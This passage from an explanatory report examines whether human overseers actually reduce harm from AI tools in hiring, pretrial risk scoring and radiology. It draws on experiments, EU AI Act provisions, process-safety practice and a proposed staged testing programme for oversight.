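Wilson, Sim and colleagues found much more compliance in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), in which 528 people screened job applicants with a simulated AI. When the AI showed no racial preference, or when there was no AI, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time. Compliance may have been higher because the candidates were similarly qualified, and a recommendation can easily decide between two people when nothing else separates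 them.

### Risk scores for Black and white defendants

Overseers can also add a bias of their own to a score. In Green and Chen's experiment, 554 people recruited online each estimated how likely 25 defendants were to miss court or be rearrested if released before trial. They saw each defendant's race, gender, age, charge and record, and a randomly chosen group also saw the risk score. All the defendants had in fact been released, so the outcomes were known. Participants earned a reward for each estimate:

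reward = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 if not. An estimate of 20% for a defendant who complied therefore earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96.

People earned an average reward of 0.756 without the score and 0.786 with it, but they would have earned 0.807 by copying it. With the score, they rated 18.3% of harmless Black defendants as high-risk, compared with 9.0% of harmless white defendants.

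To find out how far the score moved people, Green and Chen compared estimates of the same defendant with and without it:

influence = (average with score − average without) / (score − average without)

If people estimated 30% on their own and 37% after seeing a score of 40%, the score's influence would be 0.7. When the score was lower than people's own estimate, its influence was about 0.6 for both Black and white defendants, but when it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants. Green and Chen call such patterns "disparate interactions".

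When a score was higher than a person's own estimate, it raised that estimate by an average of 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants. This difference of 1.2 points could be due to chance when the analysis treats each defendant as one case.

Participants also went above the score for 30% of Black defendants and 22% of white ones. Once Green and Chen took defendants' records into account, race no longer had a significant effect on these departures. Participants were reacting to factors such as earlier convictions, which were more common among the Black defendants and which the score had already counted. The departures may not seem discriminatory to someone who compares defendants with the same record, but they will to someone who compares the two groups.

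The participants' opinions of the score's fairness were unrelated to how much its false alarm rates differed between Black and white defendants in the cases they saw.

Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, went on to study decisions, which have to balance risk against other goals. Government Technology, a trade magazine, reports that people who saw risk scores gave more weight to risk, which led to relatively harsher decisions for Black defendants. It also reports that the participants didn't seem to realise their priorities had shifted, which matters for oversight because overseers can't correct a change in their own standards that they haven't noticed.

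None of this shows that judges behave the same way. Green and Chen cite an analysis of Kentucky, which began requiring judges to use risk scores in pretrial decisions in 2011. Following the scores' recommendations would have meant releasing 90% of defendants without bail money, but the actual rate rose only to 35% before drifting back, and racial disparities didn't change. A score can have little effect on judges' bias if they largely ignore it.

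In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people in the Netherlands follow advice mainly when it fits a stereotype. In an experiment with 904 members of the public, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. But 1,345 civil servants in a similar experiment showed no such pattern.

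The civil servants took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory outcomes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more alert. If so, the result may not last. Officials may also differ from the public even without such a scandal, and a single experiment at such an unusual moment can't separate the two explanations.

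### Matched cases

A tester can check whether a protected trait changed a decision even when there is no agreed correct answer. Testers usually create two versions of the same application that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's first name. They give the versions to different recruiters, because one person who saw both would notice the duplication. The tester doesn't need to know whether the applicant deserved an interview, because both versions should get the same answer either way.

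Suppose a company runs 400 such pairs through its hiring tool and its recruiters. Both versions get an interview in 120 pairs and neither does in 220. In the other 60 pairs, only the man gets an interview in 40 and only the woman in 20. If sex made no difference, the 60 pairs should split about evenly, and chance would produce a split this uneven only about once in a hundred tests.

The interview rate is 40% for men (160 out of 400) and 35% for women (140 out of 400). The women's rate is 87.5% of the men's, so the process passes the provider's 80% rule even though the test has found good evidence of discrimination.

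To learn what the recruiters contribute, the company has to store the tool's output for each pair. If the tool alone would have favoured men by 10 percentage points and the final decisions favour them by 5, the recruiters have removed half of the gap. If the tool alone would have produced no gap, the recruiters have created the 5-point gap in the final decisions.

A pass would show that the trait had little average effect on decisions about applications like these, but the test could still miss discrimination in two ways. Half of the recruiters might favour men and the other half women, so that their biases cancel out. Changing the name also leaves the rest of the CV the same. If the tool marks people down for years of part-time work, which is more common among women, both versions of each CV lose the same points and the test doesn't detect the penalty.

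The result is of little use to a recruiter in the real-time layer, because even a failed test doesn't show which real applicants were discriminated against. Managers in the systemic layer can respond to it by hiding names or changing the tool, and then repeat the test. A regulator could also require the provider to run the test. The provider can easily put thousands of pairs through the software, but only the employer can include its own recruiters.

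### Group outcomes before and after review

A company can also compare how the groups fare under the tool's recommendations and under the final decisions. This covers everything in the real applications, including part-time work, and requires no invented applications. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* notes that such comparisons can include all members of each group or only those with the same true outcome. In hiring, the true outcome is usually unknown, so often a company can only compare all members.

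The company has to know which group each applicant belongs to. It will usually know their sex, but it may have no record of their ethnicity, and guessing it from names or addresses introduces errors.

A smaller gap after review is also weak evidence of skill. Suppose the tool recommends interviews for 50% of men and 40% of women, and an overseer reverses a random quarter of its recommendations without reading the applications. The men's rate stays at 50% and the women's rises to 45%, which halves the gap but probably makes the shortlist worse.

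A pass therefore shows that the final decisions are about equally favourable to both groups, but not that the overseer chose the right people within them. In the bank example, the loan officer nearly equalised the approval rates, at 80% and 85%, by lending to 27 people who would default. A failure doesn't prove discrimination either, because the applicants may differ in relevant ways. But it is a good reason for the systemic layer to investigate, and a compliance officer can use the same figures to require an explanation from the provider or the employer.

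### Experts and reasons

Unlike those statistical tests, a panel of experts can judge a single file. Several people who know the job and discrimination law each review a sample of decisions blind, like the expert who checked the radiologist's log. The tester can use any verdict they all share as a reference answer, and should count the remaining cases as unsettled rather than go with the majority.

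The panel's agreement needs careful measurement. If two experts each call 10% of rejections discriminatory and their opinions are completely unrelated, they will still agree in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. A standard correction, Cohen's kappa, is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the experts agree in 91% of cases and would agree in 82% by chance, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5, or half of the possible improvement over chance. An employer that reported only the 91% would make the panel look much more reliable than it is.

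A pass shows that the overseer's decisions match what the panel's experts would accept. It can't rule out a prejudice that they share with the overseer, so it helps to include people from outside the organisation. The panel's advantage is that its findings can help actual applicants, because the recruiter can still reverse a rejection if the panel finds it discriminatory soon enough. The panel's reasoning can also become the guidance on overrides that professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre lacked.

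People who disagree about outcomes may still agree that a fair procedure requires the overseer to look at the whole application, have the authority to depart from the tool, and give reasons that the applicant can challenge. *Better Together*, an article on fairness and oversight in the AI Act, includes equal treatment, the absence of discriminatory effects, accountability and empathy among the meanings of fairness. By that standard, an applicant who gets a form letter has grounds to complain even if the decision was right.

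Giving reasons makes a decision easier to contest, but the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced it. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than the others to have followed its recommendations. A recruiter may sincerely write "not enough management experience" about a woman, even if the recruiter would have interviewed a man with the same experience.

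An auditor can learn more from the recruiters' reasons by comparing them across many cases. For example, the auditor could find every applicant who lacked management experience and check how often recruiters rejected them for it. If they rejected 60% of the women and 40% of otherwise similar men, the missing experience can't fully explain the rejections. Someone handling complaints could then reopen the women's applications, and the company could decide whether the job needs management experience.

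## Deciding how much risk reduction is enough

A hospital that has measured its radiologists' detection and false override rates still has to decide whether those rates are good enough. The AI Act requires organisations to make that judgement but sets no numerical threshold.

### What the Act requires

Article 14(3) requires stronger oversight for riskier systems, but it does not specify how much oversight a given level of risk calls for.

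Article 9, on risk management, comes closer to a standard. (The European Commission's *Article 9* page gives the text as of 27 July 2026 and marks no amendments.) Providers must remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, add controls for the risks they can't eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. They must do this so that the residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who judges this or by what standard. In practice the provider judges first, because it runs the risk management system. The definitions in Springlex's *Article 9 Risk management system* define risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm.

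Article 9 also requires providers to test their systems before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". This may well apply to oversight, because paragraph 6 requires testing to ensure that the system complies with every requirement in that section of the Act, which includes Article 14. On this reading, a provider has to decide in advance how well people must be able to oversee its system, and then test whether they can. A provider might reply that Article 14 only requires people to be "enabled", so it is enough to test whether they understand the display.

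A provider that fixes a threshold in advance can't lower it after seeing the results, but it can still choose one that is easy to meet.

Two further articles cover the period after release. In the version that the EU adopted in 2024, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and Article 9 feeds this data back into the risk assessment. Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think that the system presents a risk in the Act's sense, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. (Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, shows what has changed in the Act since.)

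None of these articles sets a number for how much risk reduction is enough. A single number would hardly suit both an insulin pump and a program that ranks job applicants, but someone still has to choose a number for each.

### Four rules that disagree

The head-scan tool, for example, is wrong on 400 of 10,000 scans. If an uncorrected error counts as five units of harm and a false override as one, the tool alone causes 2,000 units. With a radiologist who has forty seconds to review each scan, the total is 1,088.

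Suppose that without the tool, the radiologists would miss 75 bleeds and report 625 that aren't there, for a total of 1,000 units. With the tool and eighty seconds per scan, they would catch 75% of its errors and wrongly override 2% of its correct outputs, which would bring the total down to 692. The hospital could instead buy the improved tool, which is wrong on 1% of scans. That tool causes 500 units on its own and 497 with a radiologist who spends forty seconds per scan.

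The table applies four possible rules to these invented figures. The numbers in brackets are the totals that each arrangement has to beat.

| Rule | 40 seconds (1,088 units) | 80 seconds (692 units) | Improved tool, 40 seconds (497 units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less harm than the AI alone | Pass (2,000) | Pass (2,000) | Pass (500) |
| Less harm than the best available comparator | Fail (1,000) | Pass (1,000) | Pass (500) |
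| Residual harm of no more than 500 units | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No further reduction at reasonable cost | Fail | Pass | Fail |

For the last row, suppose the hospital considers an hour of a radiologist's time worthwhile if it prevents at least two units of harm. Going from forty to eighty seconds takes 111 more hours and prevents 396 units, or 3.6 per hour, so the arrangement with forty seconds fails. The arrangement with eighty seconds passes because the only remaining option, a second reader, would take another 222 hours and prevent only 92 units. With the improved tool, the radiologist could prevent another 114 units by overriding it less readily, which would take almost no extra time. That arrangement therefore fails, even though it results in the least harm of the three.

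Requiring human oversight to improve on the AI alone is the break-even rule again. It is a poor test of the whole arrangement because a bad tool makes it easier to pass. A provider could make its customers' oversight look more valuable by selling them a tool with more errors to catch.

Comparing with the best available alternative protects patients from ending up worse off than before, but the result depends on what counts as available. If the hospital has too few radiologists to read every scan without the tool, the alternative with 1,000 units isn't available, and the forty-second arrangement passes. If other oversight designs also count, the rule would require the hospital to give its radiologists eighty seconds, whatever the cost. Many real systems might also fail this test, since Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two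 alone.

A fixed limit is the closest match for "acceptable" residual risk in Article 9. However, it applies regardless of where the safety comes from, so the improved tool would meet it with no overseer. A fixed limit can also rule out the best option. If the hospital rejects the eighty-second arrangement for exceeding 500 units, it goes back to radiologists working alone, and its patients suffer 1,000 units.

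The rule therefore makes most sense when an organisation can choose not to carry out the activity. Police don't have to run a face search on a badly blurred image, and a passer-by whom the software wrongly identifies gains nothing from the search. The rule also suits cases of possible discrimination, because an employer can't make up for treating women unfairly by filling its vacancies faster.

The rule about reasonable cost has a long history in British safety law, which requires employers to reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable". They must keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. UKOPA (2025), the association of British pipeline operators, gives more detailed guidance. If a safeguard moves risk to other people, the added risk counts against it, as far as the organisation controls that risk. So if the extra 111 hours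 of reading delay other patients' scans, the hospital has to subtract the harm those delays cause from the benefit of the extra reading. Organisations should relax an existing safeguard only in exceptional cases, such as when new evidence shows that a substance is far less toxic than people thought.

This rule sets no upper limit on harm, so a very harmful arrangement passes if every improvement is expensive. It also requires someone to assign a monetary value to a missed bleed.

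A regulator could combine the rules by setting a fixed limit for the most serious errors, requiring the arrangement to perform better than the available alternatives, and then using the cost rule to seek further risk reduction. The Act doesn't prescribe this combination. It seems better than any of the rules alone, although it would still sometimes rule out a tool that is better than what a hospital has now.

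Each rule also needs a way to deal with uncertainty. If the estimate of 692 units had a margin of error of 350, the true figure could be above the radiologists' 1,000. Depending on who has the burden of proof, the hospital could accept the arrangement because it is probably better, or reject it because nobody has shown that it is better.

### How much credit a person gets in a chemical plant

Engineers in the chemical industry have had to quantify human reliability for decades. In a method called layer-of-protection analysis, they estimate how often a dangerous event will begin, multiply that by each independent safeguard's probability of failure, and compare the result with a limit. Suppose a tank starts to overfill once in ten years, the operator fails to deal with the alarm one time in ten, and an automatic valve fails one time in a hundred. The tank will spill 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001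 times a year, or once in 10,000 years.

The operator's "credit" in this example is a factor of 10, which is about the most a plant can normally claim. According to HSE, the British safety regulator, analysts of a well-designed system typically assume that an operator fails to take the correct action one time in ten. A failure rate of one in a hundred may be achievable, but only if the plant takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keeps monitoring them.

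HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* sets a boundary at a risk reduction factor of 10. An alarm and a plant operator who together reduce risk by up to that factor count as a low-integrity safeguard. If the claimed reduction is greater, they count as a safety instrumented system, and BS EN 61511, the British edition of the international standard IEC 61511, applies.

Companies differ in how much risk reduction they credit to operators' responses to alarms. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), a conference abstract from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, reports that some give no credit, while others allow a factor of 100. The former HSE inspector who wrote *Alarm management* for Human Factors 101 worked on the principle that safety from major accidents must not depend on a person's response to an alarm.

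A factor of 10 also isn't automatic. Logerot, in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, asks whether plants do enough to ensure that the response really has a 90% chance of success. Bridges (2017), in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, a paper by a process-safety consultant, notes that some organisations claim the factor because they have a procedure and a training programme. Bridges rejects this and sets several conditions:

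- The operator must be independent of whatever went wrong. If an operator's mistake started the problem, the same operator gets no credit for fixing it, because the tiredness or distraction behind the mistake may still be there.
- The time needed to notice the problem, decide what to do and do it must be shorter than the time available. Bridges usually wants the operator to finish within half the time it takes for the accident to become unavoidable.
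- The site needs evidence, preferably from drills in which operators respond to simulated alarms. A late response counts as a failure.
- Somebody must audit the evidence, typically after one year and then every five years.

If the operator fails more than one time in ten, the operator gets no credit for reducing risk. If the response takes too long, the site may redesign the response, change the process to reduce the risk, or install a faster safeguard.

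For sites without drill data, Bridges offers a formula that multiplies a very low starting error rate by factors for conditions such as tiredness, poor communication and lack of practice. Under the conditions in his example, the formula gives a failure rate of about 9% for an operator who practises a response twice a year (his table has 8%). With one practice a year, the rate is 13% and the operator gets no credit. The factors are partly guesswork, and Bridges adds that drills are likely to be better because they take about as long as the calculation.

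A radiologist overseeing an AI tool has a harder job than these operators. An alarm alerts the operator to a problem, whereas a false "no bleed" looks like any other output. Bridges allows no credit for responses that require diagnosing a new kind of fault. Without a test, it would therefore be generous to assume that a radiologist misses only one error in ten. In the knee-scan experiment, clinicians gave the wrong diagnosis in a third of the cases that the tool got wrong. That error rate would have earned them no credit under Bridges' rule, even though they reduced the number of errors. If the same blurred scans mislead both the radiologist and the tool, it would also be hard to count the radiologist as independent of the tool.

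An overseer who gets no credit can stay in place, but the tool and its other safeguards have to meet the limit without her until somebody has measured what she adds. This would be a sensible default for AI systems that can kill people. Process safety's method isn't enough on its own, though, because the one-in-ten figure counts only failures to act. In medicine or hiring, false overrides can do as much harm as missed errors.

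### Medical devices

The head-scan tool is a medical device, and medical device manufacturers generally follow the risk management standard ISO 14971 (ISO, 2019). Like the AI Act, the standard doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, so manufacturers set their own criteria. But they must also verify that each risk control is in place and works. BSI's *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* describes monitoring the effectiveness of these controls as part of the risk management process.

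This matters most for warnings, the cheapest control. In *ISO 14971:2019*, an exchange on a forum for regulatory specialists, Vincins and O'Leary (2023) discuss how to verify that users can notice and understand safety information, and that it helps them use the device correctly. One way is to ask a sample of users. If a provider counted a paragraph about automation bias as a risk control, it would have to show that radiologists read the paragraph, understood it and used the tool better as a result. The experiments on warnings suggest that many providers would fail to show that radiologists used the tool better.

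Article 9(10) of the AI Act lets a provider combine its risk management with the procedures that other EU product laws already require. A device maker could therefore add the overseer to its existing list of controls and verify her contribution the way it verifies the other controls, but a provider of hiring software has no such list.

### Green's case for evidence before adoption

Green (2021) would require government agencies to do something similar. The argument goes roughly like this:

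1. Policies that require human oversight assume that people can do what the policies ask, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong and overriding it only then.
2. The evidence suggests that people can't do this.
3. Improvements to oversight, such as better explanations, are too limited to solve the problem.
4. An oversight policy that doesn't work still makes a faulty or controversial algorithm look safe. It encourages agencies to adopt the algorithm, and helps them and their vendors to escape responsibility for the harm.
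5. Agencies should therefore have to justify using an algorithm in the first place and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to review this justification, and the agency should need democratic approval before it adopts the algorithm.

People can sometimes oversee algorithms effectively. The judge in Wisconsin did better than the risk score by several measures, and staff at the child-welfare hotline resisted miscalculated scores. But if some overseers reduce harm, others add to it, and nobody can tell which are which from an agency's documents, there is good reason to ask for evidence that oversight works.

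The claim about legitimacy is harder to test, because we would need to know which algorithms agencies would have rejected if they couldn't point to a human overseer. Under the AI Act, a provider can't escape the high-risk category by adding a reviewer, but Article 9 may allow it to list an overseer among the controls that make the residual risk acceptable. The system would then reach the market partly because of a safeguard that nobody had tested.

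Green proposes that agencies test oversight in laboratory experiments, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, and continue to monitor it after adoption. Laypeople are cheaper to recruit, so they are useful for comparing early designs. Practitioners' results should count for more, because officials and members of the public sometimes react differently to the same advice. If the evidence is poor, the agency can decide not to adopt the algorithm.

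The proposal covers government. A private employer can't ask voters to approve its hiring software, but a regulator could require the employer to provide the same evidence. Green sees similar problems in companies. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes comments to the *Financial Times* that the people who review bans on Gmail accounts have many cases and a tight schedule.

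### Cost, small firms and different settings

Good tests are expensive. A single experiment is often inconclusive, so Langer and colleagues suggest that regulators may need reviews that pool many experiments.

Other industries do run such tests, however. US rules require nuclear power plants to test their operators every year on abnormal procedures. Bridges reports that operators at one plant each spend 60 hours a year, about 3% of their working time, demonstrating responses to critical alarms. He believes chemical plants could manage with a tenth of that or less. In his example, 20 operators each respond to 130 alarm conditions described on index cards. A complete round takes 2,600 answers, but a site can test a random sample instead. A hospital could spend a similar amount of time testing the oversight of a tool that might miss a fatal bleed. A smaller test would be reasonable for a system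 that could do less harm.

Testing before adoption can also harm patients by delaying arrangements that would have helped them. In the invented figures, if testing delays the eighty-second arrangement by 10,000 scans, radiologists work alone for those scans and patients suffer 308 more units of harm. The delay is worthwhile only if enough of the arrangements that hospitals want to adopt turn out to be harmful, and nobody knows what share of them are.

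A small firm that hires five people a year will never see enough applications to measure its recruiter's detection rate. The provider could instead test recruiters from many small customers together and publish the conditions under which they did well, such as ten minutes per application. The firm would then only have to show that it meets those conditions. This would favour large providers that can afford the tests, unless public bodies or trade associations paid for shared ones. But exempting small firms altogether would be hard to defend to applicants, for whom a rejection matters just as much when the employer is small.

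The objection about different settings is the most serious. Judges in Wisconsin and Utah used the same risk score in almost opposite ways, so a good result from one court or hospital may not hold in another. Supporters of testing can rightly answer that this makes local tests more necessary, but it also weakens the demand for evidence before adoption. A hospital can't observe its own radiologists using the tool at their normal pace until it has the tool, so some of the evidence has to come from a limited trial period.

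### A staged test programme

Testing in stages can keep costs down by ruling out bad arrangements before the expensive tests. No law or standard prescribes the programme in the table. The kinds of test come from the sources in the last column, while the order, pass marks and consequences are suggestions for the head-scan tool.

| Stage | What happens | Pass mark | If it fails | Draws on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
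| Documents | An auditor checks that overseers have the necessary time, authority and controls | Nothing essential is missing | Fix the gap before any further tests | EDPS, AESIA |
| Simulation | The provider has radiologists from several hospitals read scans with correct and wrong outputs | Less harm than the tool alone and the radiologists alone | Redesign and repeat | FDA, Green |
| Planted cases | The hospital adds archived scans to its radiologists' work during a pilot, while a second radiologist checks the real ones | At least 90% of large bleeds caught, and no more than 3% of correct outputs overridden | Restrict the tool, repeat the pilot or don't deploy | Buser and colleagues, Bridges |
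| Monitored use | An expert regularly reviews a random sample of accepted and overridden outputs | Harm stays below the limit set at the start | Suspend use and return to an earlier stage | Articles 26 and 72 |

Before the first stage, the hospital and the provider should write down the pass marks, the comparator, how many false overrides are as bad as one missed bleed, and how confident they need to be in the results. Article 9 already requires something like this for the provider's own tests. The 90% pass mark applies only to large bleeds because requiring a high detection rate for all errors could push radiologists to override too often. The hospital needs enough planted cases to test against that mark, or a pass will mostly reflect luck.

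The pilot needs the second radiologist because the hospital doesn't yet know whether the first one is a good safeguard. Using two radiologists makes the pilot slow and expensive, so it should have an end date.

A pass applies only to the arrangement that the hospital tested. It should test again when:

- the provider changes the model, its settings or the display
- the hospital starts to use a new scanner or scans a different group of patients
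- reading time per scan falls noticeably, or many of the radiologists are new
- the tool's error rate changes in either direction, since an improvement can make the same overseer useless
- the override rate changes sharply and nobody can explain why
- someone suffers serious harm, or a radiologist catches a new kind of error
- a year has passed since the last test.

Langer and colleagues raise system updates and staff changes as possible reasons to retest. The yearly interval comes from the nuclear industry, and the other triggers are part of the synthesis. A retest doesn't always have to start from the beginning. After a cut in reading time, the hospital can go straight to planted cases, but with a new model it should go back to simulation.

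The hospital should also decide how it will respond to a failed test before it sees any results. Once it has paid for the tool and rearranged its shifts, it has an incentive to dismiss a bad result as a fluke. If the tool is good but the radiologist adds nothing, as in the example with a 1% error rate, the hospital could keep the tool but send her only the scans on which it is least certain. If she misses too many large bleeds, the hospital could add a safeguard that doesn't depend on her, or stop using the tool for patients with a high risk of bleeding. If none of these changes brings the harm below the limit, the hospital shouldn't deploy the tool, or should withdraw it if it is already in use.

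The hospital can withdraw the tool only if it can still manage without it. It needs to keep enough radiologists and have them regularly read some scans unaided, since the Polish colonoscopy study suggests that doctors may lose skill within months. A hospital that has halved its radiology staff since buying the tool can't switch it off for six weeks while the provider fixes a fault, even if its test plan requires this.
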